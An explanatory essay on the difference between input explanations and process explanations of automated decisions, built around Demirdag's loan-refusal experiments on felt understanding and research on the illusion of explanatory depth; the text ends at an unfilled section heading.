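# Input explanations and the feeling of understanding how a decision was made

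## What is the difference between explaining why a decision was made and how it was made?

When a bank refuses a loan, it can explain the refusal in two ways. An *input explanation* lists the information a decision-maker used, such as the applicant's debts and her record of paying bills. A *process explanation* describes how the decision-maker combined that information to produce the outcome, such as how much each item counted and what cut-off the applicant missed. Someone given only the input explanation does not know the process, but experiments suggest that such people still rate their understanding of it higher.

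The distinction also applies to human decisions, but most recent interest in it comes from automated ones. Banks use algorithms to assess credit applications, and employers use them to rank CVs. Many of these systems combine thousands or millions of variables, and researchers in explainable AI look for ways to make their decisions understandable. The computer scientist Miller (2019) points out in *Explainable artificial intelligence* that experts who understand the algorithms and can build them often cannot work out why an algorithm reached a particular decision. An organisation that cannot work this out can still list the inputs the algorithm used.

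### Inputs, process and output

Demirdag (2022), in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a doctoral dissertation whose first chapter is also a paper with the supervisor, Suzanne Shu, divides a decision into three parts. The inputs are the "why" of the decision, the process is the "how", and the output is the "what". The ordinary notation for a function fits this division:

y = f(x)

Here x stands for the inputs, f for the process and y for the output.

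In one of the dissertation's scenarios, a bank turns down a loan application and lists four things behind its assessment: the applicant's stability (time at the current address and in the current job), debt-to-income ratio, assets, and record of paying bills on time and in full. All of these are about x. The applicant already knows y, because the bank said no. But she has learned very little about f, because the same list could be true of banks that use different rules. The bank might refuse everyone whose debts exceed a fixed share of income and use the other three items only in close cases, or it might add up points, so that large assets make up for heavy debts.

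Demirdag gives practical reasons for a company to disclose the inputs to a decision (x) but not the algorithm that processes them (f). Competitors could copy a proprietary algorithm if it were disclosed, and most customers could not read the source code. If the system keeps learning from new data, f may be different next month, but the inputs remain knowable.

### What people mean by "why"

Calling the inputs the "why" is a choice, and other writers choose differently. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" might get any of these replies:

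- The information considered: "We looked at your job history, debts, assets and payment record."
- The factor that tipped this case: "Your debts are too high for your income."
- A justification: "Many people with debts like yours fail to repay, so lending to you would have been irresponsible."
- The purpose: "We have this rule to keep our losses on unpaid loans low."

All four could be true of the same refusal, and she could know one without knowing the others. Everyday questions can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, the psychologists Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020) use the example "Why do trees have leaves?", which can be a question about how the leaves grew or what they are for. Listeners may settle on one reading without noticing the other.

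Researchers and standards bodies have not agreed on what "how" and "why" mean either. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues, 2020) also contrasts the two in discussing companies that turn customers down. Its "how" is the mechanism, much like Demirdag's, but its "why" is the goal that the algorithm serves, whereas Demirdag's is a list of inputs. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, ties "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability, and "why" to interpretability, which covers both the reason for a decision and its meaning for the user.

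A bank can justify a refusal by citing facts that played no part in the decision. According to the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, transparency in AI means both that people can see how and why a model behaved as it did and that the model's owners can justify the process openly. A bank could meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

From here on, "why", as opposed to "how", refers to the information considered, as in Demirdag. A *purpose explanation*, which some papers call teleological, states the goal that a rule serves. The factor that decided the case is harder to classify as "why" or "how", because naming it reveals something about f.

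### From a list of inputs to the full rule

An explanation can disclose more or less about how a decision was made, and a made-up lending rule shows what each level of disclosure adds. Suppose a bank gives every applicant 50 points. It adds 2 points for each year in the current job and half a point for each $1,000 of assets. It subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of the debt-to-income ratio and 10 points for each missed payment. It lends to anyone who scores 30 or more.

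The applicant has been in her job for 3 years, has a debt-to-income ratio of 45%, owns $20,000 in assets and has missed one payment. Her score is 50 + 6 + 10 − 45 − 10 = 11, and the bank refuses her application. The average applicant, with 5 years in the job, a ratio of 30%, $30,000 in assets and no missed payments, scores 45.

| What the bank discloses | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Categories of input | "We considered your time in your job, debt-to-income ratio, assets and payment record." |
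| Her own values | "We have you down for 3 years, 45%, $20,000 and one missed payment." |
| Influence of each input | "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 15 points on debt, 10 on the missed payment, 5 on assets and 4 on time in your job." |
| A change that would alter the outcome | "With a debt-to-income ratio of 26% and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan." |
| The full rule | The points formula and the cut-off of 30. |

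An explanation starts to cover the process when the bank tells an applicant how much each input influenced the decision, not just what her own values were. Her values are useful because she can check them and object if a missed payment on her record belongs to somebody else. But they only specify the input, x. Together with the refusal, they tell her one fact about the decision rule, f, which is that it gives "no" for x, and countless rules do that. Once the bank tells her that debt lowered her score by 15 points, she has learned something about how it combines the information.

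A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its effect on one particular output. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Both are partial process explanations, but one can't always be inferred from the other. The attribution identifies debt as the applicant's biggest problem, yet an average debt ratio of 30% would not have got her the loan, because she would have scored 26, still four points short.

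The boundary is also a little blurred on the input side. If the bank's list is complete, it rules out any f that uses her postcode. A "debt-to-income ratio" is the result of a small calculation. Readers of the phrase will also guess from general knowledge that more debt counts against her, which is probably right, but the bank has not confirmed it. The order of the rows is rough too, since one counterfactual may reveal less about f than a full set of attributions. The dissertation's loan scenario still belongs at the bottom of the scale, because it lists categories without values.

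Miller notes that explainability has no agreed definition and offers a stricter working one, under which a decision is explainable if someone can understand why it came out as it did and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. Neither the categories nor the applicant's own values would meet this definition.

### Two other vocabularies

The word "process" can mislead as much as "why". *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) is a workbook that summarises guidance from the Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. It divides explanations into process-based and outcome-based ones, and uses "process" to mean governance. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a specific result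 in plain language. An explanation of how a model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs is therefore outcome-based.

A bank could report that it tested its model for bias and named a manager for refused applicants to contact. In the workbook's terms, this is a process-based explanation, and it gives no information about f.

Leslie and Briggs apply this division to six types of explanation. The "data explanation" is the closest in their workbook to an input explanation, since it covers what data went into a particular decision and how the organisation used it. They label the "rationale explanation" the "why?" of a decision, but it includes how the system's components transform inputs into outputs, which is largely what Demirdag calls the how. Two organisations, each following one of these texts, could both promise to explain their "process" and produce quite different documents.

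In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) ask the more basic question of what makes anything an explanation. Their example is again a refused loan. They argue that "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for the refusal, but it explains the refusal no better than "Because I said so" explains to a child why there is no more candy. They say that to count as a practical explanation, a reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true.

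Whether an answer counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. Someone asked "Why is that car red?" could answer that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, or that the dealer had no other colour left. The first answer suits a physics lesson but would be useless to someone who doesn't know what a wavelength is. Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can decide for another person whether something is an explanation, and that no single answer from an automated system will explain its decision to everyone.

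On this account, a list of inputs can be a good explanation. It may be all an applicant needs if she suspects the bank of using her medical records. But if she wants to know what to change before she applies again, the same list gives her almost nothing to act on. The account seems right, so the complaint against input explanations has to be that people take them to answer a question about f, not that they explain nothing.

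The condition about truth deserves more caution. Besold and Uckelman defend it with the history of atomic models, several of which had real explanatory power although later models replaced them. For decisions about people, many readers will want something stricter, usually called a *faithful explanation*, which must describe the process that produced the output and not merely be plausible. In Miller's example, an online shop recommends a book and explains that the customer recently viewed another title whose buyers also bought this one. That pattern may be real, but the shop may be recommending the book because it has too many copies in the warehouse.

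### One decision or all of them

Process explanations can also be *local*, covering one decision, or *global*, covering how the system behaves over all cases. Besold and Uckelman, following work by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, make nearly the same distinction, between explanations of an individual decision and explanations of the decision mechanism. Before the bank decides, it can normally explain only the mechanism, unless the model is so simple and fully specified that one can predict the reasons for a given decision. Afterwards, it can explain both.

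In the made-up example, the 15 points lost on debt and the 26% threshold are local, since both describe this applicant's case. An applicant with a different debt ratio would have lost a different number of points on debt, and one with more assets could have got the loan with a debt ratio above 26%. The points formula is global, and anyone who has it can also work out every local explanation with pen and paper. This is no longer practical with large models, which is why Miller's experts know how the algorithm works in general but still cannot explain a single decision. Miller adds that people struggle to hold more than five to seven variables in mind at once when they look for the reason behind a decision, so even a complete and accurate statement of f may not help a reader understand it.

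### Felt and tested understanding

Whether someone has understood a process is a separate question from what the bank disclosed. Researchers measure understanding in two ways, one of which is *felt understanding*, meaning any self-rating of understanding. Demirdag measures a kind of felt understanding called *perceived process transparency*, which is how well people say they understand the process behind a decision. Participants rate this from 1 ("little to no understanding") to 7 ("detailed and deep understanding"), and nobody checks whether their ratings are accurate.

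*Tested understanding* is how well people do when asked to predict, explain or correct what a decision-maker does. For the made-up bank, an examiner might describe a new applicant with ten years in the job, a debt-to-income ratio of 30%, no assets and two missed payments, and ask whether she gets the loan. Someone with the formula can work out that she scores 20 and doesn't get it, while someone with only the list of four categories has to guess.

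The two measures can disagree. Demirdag cites earlier consumer research in which how much people thought they knew was only weakly related to how much they actually knew. A well-known example of this gap is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after. Both ratings measure felt understanding, and the attempt to explain serves as an informal test between them.

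Demirdag also applies the word "illusion" to input explanations, meaning that consumers believe they have been told how a decision was made when they have been told only why. A seven-point scale can show that a list of inputs raises people's ratings of their understanding, but a test is needed to show that their knowledge of the process has not increased as much.

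## Does telling people the inputs make them feel that they understand the process?

In an experiment by Demirdag, people who were told the inputs felt that they understood the process better. Participants imagined that their bank had refused them a loan. Those who read a list of the inputs rated their understanding of the process at 4.53 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.15 for those who read nothing about how the bank had decided. It is less clear that they were wrong to give a higher rating, because a list of inputs does contain some information about how a bank decides, and nobody tested what the participants knew.

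The loan experiment is the last of Demirdag's five studies, which had 2,535 participants in total. All five were preregistered, meaning that the researcher recorded the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. When the dissertation came out in 2022, the *Journal of Consumer Research* had invited a third round of revisions to a version of the chapter that reports these studies.

The first four studies measured how well people think they understand a decision when they make it themselves, when another person makes it, and when an algorithm makes it. Nobody in these studies received a list of inputs, so their ratings provide a baseline for judging the loan experiment.

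### Ratings before anyone explains anything

In study 1a, 294 students at a US university imagined using a dating app. Some read that they would choose a date from five people each week, and others that the app's algorithm would choose for them. They rated how well they understood the processes behind the choice. Demirdag adapted the rating scale from earlier work by Sloman and Rabb and used it in all five studies. The average rating was 4.70 for their own choice and 3.65 for the algorithm's. The students also trusted their own choice more (4.93 against 3.88), although they were about equally willing to go on the date (4.97 and 4.82). People like to choose for themselves, which might have affected all their answers, but the gaps in understanding and trust remained after an adjustment for this preference.

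In Study 1b, 296 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, bet on one spin of a simulated roulette wheel for real money, a bonus of up to 50 cents. Either they picked red or black, or an app picked for them. Before giving any ratings, they wrote down how they or the app had chosen the colour. Writing such an account can make people more modest about what they understand, but participants still rated their understanding higher for their own choice (4.82) than for the app's (3.74).

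This result is slightly odd because red and black are equally likely to win on a fair wheel, and a bet on either loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. Someone who picks red because she likes red may well know why she picked it, but it's hard to see what a "detailed and deep understanding" of the choice would consist of. Participants also trusted their own ability to pick a colour more than the app's (5.15 against 4.47), though there is no such ability. But they did not bet more on colours they had chosen (an average of $15.47) than on colours the app had chosen ($15.85).

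Comparing oneself only with an algorithm can't show whether people find algorithms in particular hard to understand or find everyone else hard to understand too. In study 2, Demirdag therefore added a comparison with another person. The 456 participants drove regularly and had never been in an accident that caused serious injury. Each read one of three versions of a crash in which two pedestrians step into a crosswalk and the car swerves into a concrete barrier, severely injuring the participant. The driver is the participant in one version, an Uber driver in another, and the car itself in the third.

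People rated their understanding of their own decision at 5.29, the Uber driver's at 4.87 and the self-driving car's at 3.77. Their trust ratings followed the same order, at 4.91, 3.91 and 3.24. Understanding differed by only 0.42 points between themselves and the driver, but by 1.10 points between the driver and the car's algorithm.

None of the versions gave a reason for the swerve, so these differences came from what the participants already believed about drivers and self-driving cars. The ratings could still be accurate, because someone who drives every day probably does know why another driver would swerve to avoid two pedestrians, and probably knows less about the software. But people may also overestimate how well they understand other people. In experiments described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people who had first tried to explain how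 a person or an algorithm would decide gave lower ratings, and the difference was larger for the person.

The algorithms in these three studies were unfamiliar to most participants. To find an algorithm that people already liked for study 3, Demirdag asked 250 people about fourteen services, including Netflix, Spotify and Uber. They preferred the algorithm's choice to their own only for Google Maps. In the main study, 588 participants imagined looking for a hardware store. In the Google versions, they either chose one of three stores themselves or clicked "I'm Feeling Lucky" to let Google's algorithm choose. In the Google Maps versions, either they or the algorithm chose one of three routes.

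Participants rated their own choice as easier to understand than the algorithm's in both settings. The regression coefficients imply a gap of about 1.75 points for the Google search and 1.10 points for Google Maps. The gaps in trust were about 0.83 and 0.11 points, and the gap for Google Maps was not distinguishable from zero. So people trusted Google Maps to pick a route about as much as they trusted themselves, though they felt they understood its choice much less. Demirdag takes this to mean that felt understanding matters less for trust once people are used to an algorithm. That seems right, and it also means that a company whose product works well for long enough can earn trust without making anyone feel that they understand the process.

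### A refused loan, with and without a list of inputs

In Study 4, Demirdag varied what people learned about the inputs. The 901 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, read that their bank had rejected their loan application. Some read that a bank agent had evaluated it, and others that the bank's algorithm had. Each participant saw one of six versions, which combined the two kinds of evaluator with three levels of disclosure.

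In the version with a list, participants read that the agent or algorithm had based the assessment on stability, debt-to-income ratio, assets and payment record. In the confidential version, they read that the assessment rested on "inputs that are strictly confidential". In the version without the inputs, they learned only who or what had evaluated the application.

All participants then answered four questions on seven-point scales. They rated their satisfaction with the decision, their trust in the agent's or algorithm's ability to decide on the loan, their likelihood of using the bank again and, last of all, their understanding of the processes behind the refusal. These are the averages, with agents and algorithms combined:

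| What participants read about the inputs | Perceived process transparency | Trust | Satisfaction | Likelihood of using the bank again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of four inputs | 4.53 | 3.60 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| Nothing | 3.15 | 2.97 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| "Strictly confidential" | 2.67 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.04 |

The list, four short lines about the inputs, raised perceived process transparency by 1.38 points over no information and by 1.86 points over confidentiality. This effect was somewhat larger than that of replacing a self-driving car with a human driver in study 2. Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so there is little doubt that the list caused the increase.

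The comparison with people who read nothing is fairer. Applicants who read "strictly confidential" learn that the bank has reasons and won't share them, and some participants may have given the bank lower ratings for that. Some of the 1.86 points may therefore reflect annoyance or suspicion in the confidential group rather than an effect of the list.

On average, people who read the list rated their understanding slightly above 4, the scale's midpoint, which stands for "moderate understanding". They were still unhappy with the refusal, and their trust in the bank's decision-maker was below the midpoint. More surprisingly, people who had read nothing about how the bank decided averaged 3.15, closer to "moderate understanding" than to "little to no understanding", presumably because they had some idea of how banks treat loan applications in general.

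In the dissertation's results table, some F values for the comparison between the confidential version and the one that left the inputs out appear to be misprints. An F value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The table pairs an F of 9.30 for satisfaction with a p value of .884, but with this many participants the p value would be about .002. Two other F values for this comparison, 40.70 and 40.87, also appear in the results table for the car accident, so someone probably copied them by mistake. A regression elsewhere in the chapter implies an F of about 12.6 for the difference in transparency, not 40.87. The means are safer to use because they fit the regression coefficients.

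It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond refused loans. In a smaller follow-up study of Spotify playlists, Demirdag found that people who could see the inputs rated their understanding only 0.23 points higher than people who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .107). Study 4 had no version in which the bank approved the loan, and people may care more about explanations after bad news. Preliminary results described in LexTech Institute's *Opening the Black Box* are consistent with this, as transparency made people more willing to use an AI decision-making system when the outcome was negative, such as a rejected loan application.

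### Bank agents and algorithms

Demirdag expected the list of inputs to increase people's feeling of understanding more for algorithms than for bank agents. The reasoning was that people start out thinking they understand algorithms less, so an explanation can add more. The chapter concludes that the effects are "especially notable for algorithms", but the evidence for this is weak.

The relevant statistic is the interaction, which measures how much more the list raised trust in the algorithm than in the agent. The coefficients imply increases of roughly 0.86 points for the algorithm and 0.39 points for the agent, compared with no information. The interaction has a p value of .047, just under the usual threshold of .05. For satisfaction, the increases were about 1.16 and 0.75 points, and the interaction's p value was .069. A common correction for testing two outcomes would lower the threshold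 to .025, and neither interaction would be significant.

If algorithms gain more trust because people start out understanding them less, listing the inputs should also raise perceived process transparency more for algorithms than for agents, but Demirdag reports no such interaction. The interaction it did find for transparency involved confidentiality. Compared with saying nothing, calling the inputs confidential lowered transparency ratings by about 0.8 points for the agent but only about 0.2 points for the algorithm, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Perhaps people assume they can more or less follow a bank agent's thinking until they hear that it's secret, but never assumed this about the algorithm.

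The safest conclusion is that a list of inputs makes people feel better informed whether a computer or a bank employee makes the decision. This suggests that people don't respond to the list only because they find computers mysterious.

### Does feeling informed lead to trust?

Demirdag proposes a chain of causes. The list makes people feel that they understand the process, this feeling makes them trust the decision-maker, and trust makes them more satisfied with the decision. To test it, the dissertation uses a serial mediation analysis, which estimates the strength of each link with a regression and multiplies the results. For the comparison between the list and confidentiality, this gives

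0.930 × 0.186 × 0.578 ≈ 0.100

The link from the list to perceived process transparency is 0.930, the link from transparency to trust is 0.186, and the link from trust to satisfaction is 0.578. The 95% confidence interval for the product of these three numbers runs from 0.064 to 0.144, so the product is unlikely to be zero.

But it is also small. The analysis codes the list as 1 and confidentiality as −1, so the difference between the two groups is twice the product. That is 0.2 points of satisfaction, out of a total difference of 0.98, so the chain in Demirdag's account covers about a fifth of the gain. A larger share, about 0.29 points, runs from the list to trust and on to satisfaction without passing through felt understanding. Another 0.37 points or so passes through neither. People might, for example, appreciate the courtesy of an explanation, or feel relieved that the bank looked at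 sensible things like debts and unpaid bills. They would then be more satisfied whether or not they felt that they understood the process.

Even the fifth is uncertain, because mediation analysis cannot establish what causes what. Demirdag randomly assigned the list, but nobody can randomly assign a feeling of understanding, so the links between understanding, trust and satisfaction are correlations. Someone who trusts the bank may be more generous when she rates how well she understands it. The order of the questions makes this worse, because participants rated their satisfaction and trust, the supposed effects, before their understanding, the supposed cause. They may also have wanted their answers to be consistent.

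The roulette study is a partial exception, since participants rated their understanding first, then their trust, then their comfort with the bet. The same kind of chain appeared in the data, so question order is less likely to explain the whole pattern. But the links are still correlations, and the roulette players weren't comparing anything like a list of inputs.

Felt understanding statistically accounts for the entire gap in trust between the Uber driver and the self-driving car in study 2, but only about 40% of the gap between the list and confidentiality conditions in study 4. If both figures are roughly right, an explanation also changes people's trust in ways other than making them feel that they understand.

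### An illusion or a reasonable update

Demirdag concludes that the higher ratings reflect an "illusion of an explanation of how", yet recommends that companies gain trust by sharing the inputs to their algorithms instead of trying to explain the workings. Amazon, for example, could reveal some of the information behind its "Amazon's Choice" badge without revealing how it selects the products. If Demirdag is right about the illusion, companies that follow this advice would gain trust by leaving customers with a false belief. The advice is fairly harmless if customers do learn something real from the inputs.

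The dissertation is not entirely consistent about which of these it means, since it also suggests that participants "inferred the underlying decision process" from the inputs. Such an inference can be correct. An applicant who infers from the list of inputs that heavy debts count against her is probably right, and it would be strange to call that an illusion.

The main objection to Demirdag's reading is that the inputs are part of the process, so a higher rating may be a reasonable response to the list. A simplified example shows how much an applicant could learn from the list. Suppose the bank sorts each of the four inputs into "good" or "bad", which makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of applicant. A lending rule gives a yes or no for each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Before reading the list, the applicant might have thought that any of ten facts about her could matter, including her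 postcode and her medical history. Ten facts sorted the same way make 1,024 kinds of applicant and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

Most people would assume that a good payment record or a low debt ratio can never hurt an application. Only 168 of the 65,536 rules fit this assumption for all four inputs, including one that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody. So the applicant has good reason to feel that she knows more than before. But the remaining rules are very different. One refuses anyone with a bad debt ratio, however good the rest of her application is, and another refuses only people who are bad on all four inputs. Real banks also use exact figures rather than just "good" and "bad", which leaves far more rules open.

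On this view, participants who read the list should have given a higher rating than participants who read nothing, and the only question is how much higher. The scale doesn't define how much of a rule someone has to know to deserve a 4 or a 5, so nobody can say whether 4.53 is too high, too low or about right.

Demirdag had no group of participants who read the full rule, so there is no benchmark for the rating of 4.53. If such a group had rated their understanding at 6.5, say, 4.53 would look sensible for people who knew the inputs and had to guess the rest. If they had given 4.6, people would seem unable to feel the difference between a list of inputs and an account of the process, which would be good evidence for an illusion. In research on refused customers by Tomaino and colleagues, as described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*,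 some people did learn the mechanism behind the refusal, but they rated fairness and satisfaction, which are not the same as felt understanding. People who learned only the algorithm's purpose found the refusal just as fair and satisfying, which suggests that people don't always value an account of the mechanism more than a simpler explanation.

The wording of the question adds to the doubt. Participants rated how well they understood "the processes behind" the refusal, and many people would count looking at someone's debts and assets as part of that process. They had no reason to separate inputs from process as Demirdag does. Even the dissertation does not always keep the two separate. A follow-up study on fairness measures process transparency by asking people how well they understand *why* the bank refused the loan, which is a question about inputs under Demirdag's definition. Participants'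 answers may have been quite accurate for the question as they understood it.

Some evidence counts against the reasonable-update view, which assumes that people raise their ratings because they have learned something. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing they could read an explanation of an algorithm gave people a sense of understanding it, even if they never opened the explanation. Those who never opened it received no information about how the algorithm worked, so their sense of understanding could not be a reasonable update. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), which reports two studies of a system that gave feedback about emotion, found that users often judged transparency by simple heuristics rather than careful thought. Study 4's participants may have used a heuristic like "the bank gave me reasons, so I understand".

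Demirdag compares the effect of the bank's list to a well-known 1978 finding by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz that people are more likely to comply with a request if it comes with an explanation, even an empty one. The comparison is suggestive but not very close, because complying with a request is not the same as claiming to understand it, and the bank's list was not empty. A closer test would give some participants a list with no useful content, such as "your application form and our records", and measure how much of the 1.38-point increase remained.

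People probably learned something from four specific and relevant inputs, but they are unlikely to have worked out how many lending rules the list left out and adjusted their ratings to match. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the increase came from what people learned and how much from their overlooking the missing rules.

Study 4 could not have tested participants' understanding without changing the scenario. The imaginary bank had no lending rule, only four inputs and a refusal, so a question like "Would this bank have lent to someone with half your debts?" had no correct answer. A researcher would first have to invent a rule, such as the points system with a cut-off of 30, and then ask participants to apply it to new applicants. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) did test non-technical users who had seen explanations of individual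 AI outputs, and found that the users' perceived understanding fell when it was examined.

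## Why would a list of inputs feel like an account of the process?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people think they understand things better than they do, and any of them might help explain the loan experiment. Most of the evidence comes from research on things like zippers, tax policies and judges, so applying it to a list of inputs takes some care.

People who read the list of inputs claimed to understand the refusal better than people who read nothing about the inputs, and the cause of that difference has to involve the list. A general tendency to overrate one's own knowledge can't explain it, because people were assigned to the groups at random and both groups presumably had the tendency to the same degree. That tendency might explain why even the people who read nothing about the inputs claimed some understanding.

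### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these items, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again. Many later studies use only the core of this procedure, in which people rate, explain and re-rate.

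Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The usual interpretation is that people notice a gap in their understanding when they try to explain. Someone who rates her understanding of zippers a 5 starts writing about the teeth and the slider, gets stuck, and realises that she never knew how the slider locks the teeth together.

Rozenblit and Keil found this drop for devices and natural phenomena, but little or none for film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. They concluded that the illusion was more than ordinary overconfidence. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) found that children showed the same contrast between devices and procedures.

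A lending rule is a procedure, but people probably judge their knowledge of it less accurately than their knowledge of a procedure like cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people judge procedures well because they are routine and easy to recall, and people have usually cooked pasta themselves. A refused applicant has never carried out the bank's procedure or watched anyone else do it, so she probably overestimates how well she understands it, as people do with zippers.

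The illusion of explanatory depth is a pattern rather than a cause. By itself, it explains how highly people rate their understanding, but not why a list of inputs would raise those ratings. Some of the causes psychologists have suggested for the illusion explain this better.

### Confusing what something does with how it works

According to *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003), one cause of the illusion is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. Most people know what a zipper is for and how to use one. When asked how well they understand how it works, they recall this knowledge and count it as understanding the mechanism.

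Rozenblit and Keil's own evidence for this was weak. They reasoned that the confusion can't arise for earthquakes or tides, which have no function, so the illusion should be smaller for natural phenomena than for devices. It was smaller, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p < .07), and they called the confusion only "a small factor".

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested the idea more directly. In their first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices. Half of the students saw photographs of the devices whole, and the others saw them with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. The spray bottle was the only device without a clear difference. The photographs of exposed parts may have made students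 think about mechanisms, as Zemla and Corral intended. But someone who sees parts she doesn't recognise also learns that she understands the device less well than she thought, so it would be reasonable for her to lower her rating.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing no photographs. Before rating each device, some of the 381 students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, such as "Scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound." Others judged statements about what things are for, and a third group judged none. Ratings averaged 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about function, and 5.11 with no statements. The statements about function made no difference, perhaps because people think about function anyway, though Zemla and Corral warn against reading much into this. The drop after statements about mechanisms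 was small, and those statements were harder to judge, so some students may just have felt less clever.

The function of a lending rule is its purpose, such as keeping losses on unpaid loans low. Demirdag's list didn't include a purpose, but "debt-to-income ratio" and a record of paying bills make one easy to guess. An applicant who reads them may think "they wanted to know whether I'd pay them back". She is probably right, and she may count this as understanding how the bank decided. Zemla and Corral connect the confusion with attribute substitution, a broader habit of answering an easier question than the one asked. The applicant can judge whether the bank's reasons make sense to her much more easily than whether she knows how it weighed them.

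The question's vagueness may also contribute. Zemla and Corral describe earlier work by Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla in which people gave lower initial ratings when asked how a pen's parts enable it to work than when asked how a pen works. Demirdag asked about "the processes behind" the refusal, which is closer to asking how a pen works. The same people might have given a lower rating if asked how the bank combined the four items.

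The bank's list raised felt understanding, which is surprising if seeing the parts of a stapler lowers it, because a list of inputs also shows people some of the parts of a decision. Rozenblit and Keil did find that people felt they understood devices better when more of the parts were visible, but Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts.

A more likely reason for the difference is familiarity. Most people are familiar with debts and unpaid bills, but not with the springs inside a stapler. People often judge their understanding within seconds, from cues such as how familiar something is and how easily they can take it in. These cues can be misleading. In a study by Lawson that Zemla and Corral describe, most people made mistakes about where a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame go, and so did many experts. An applicant may similarly mistake knowing what a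 debt is for knowing what the bank does with it. If so, a list of unfamiliar inputs, such as "revolving utilisation" or "thin-file indicator", should add less to the applicant's feeling of understanding.

### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of another

The rate, explain and re-rate procedure is the standard way to show that people overrate their understanding, but it may not measure exactly what psychologists thought. If trying to explain a zipper exposes gaps in someone's knowledge of zippers, she should lower her rating for zippers but not for snow.

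Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) checked this in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. In the first two experiments, all six were mechanical devices. The third mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The second and third experiments also had a control group, who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining. The table shows how far the average ratings fell on a 7-point scale.

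| Experiment | The thing people explained | The other five things | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain one thing, people lowered their ratings for other things at least as much as for the thing they had tried to explain. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works slightly raised their rating for speedometers and lowered their ratings for everything else.

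Copying out a paragraph about a bedroom also lowered ratings a little. Copying can't have shown anyone how much they knew about zippers, so part of the usual drop must come from something else, such as having time to reconsider or suspecting that the researchers wouldn't ask the same question twice without a reason. Earlier studies with control groups had usually found no such drop, but their designs were different.

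Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that participants in these experiments gave all their second ratings on one page, which invited them to compare the items. Her own experiment kept the ratings apart. The 69 students whose answers she analysed rated twelve devices, explained six of them, re-rated each of these straight after explaining it, and re-rated the other six at the end. Ratings fell more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, though she had expected them to fall less. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, because by the end the students had more experience of getting stuck on explanations. Still, explaining one thing seems to affect how well people think they understand other things too.

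Wilson also mentions regression to the mean as a rival explanation of the illusion. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate something again. This could explain why someone who gave a 7 later gives a 5, but it shouldn't lower the average of a whole group, because people who first gave a 1 should move up for the same reason.

The broader drop has two possible explanations. People may hold many separate illusions, and one failure may make them doubt all of them. Or they may be overconfident in general, in which case the illusion of explanatory depth is not a special illusion about mechanisms. Meyers and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment by Roeder and Nelson in which trying to explain how to boil an egg, which most people can do, also lowered people's ratings of their other knowledge. That result makes general overconfidence harder to dismiss, though Wilson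 doubts that Roeder's later experiments are reliable.

The measure still has some validity. In Wilson's experiment, students whose explanations contained fewer causal links lowered their ratings more, as we would expect if they were noticing how little they had managed to write. But ratings can also fall for other reasons, so the size of a drop doesn't measure the size of a specific illusion. Suppose a researcher asked people who had read the bank's list to explain the bank's decision, and their ratings fell from 4.5 to 4.0. They might have discovered that they had learned less from the list than they thought, or they might have become more modest about everything. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to put people who hadn't read the list through the same procedure and see whether their ratings fell less.

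### Reasons and mechanisms

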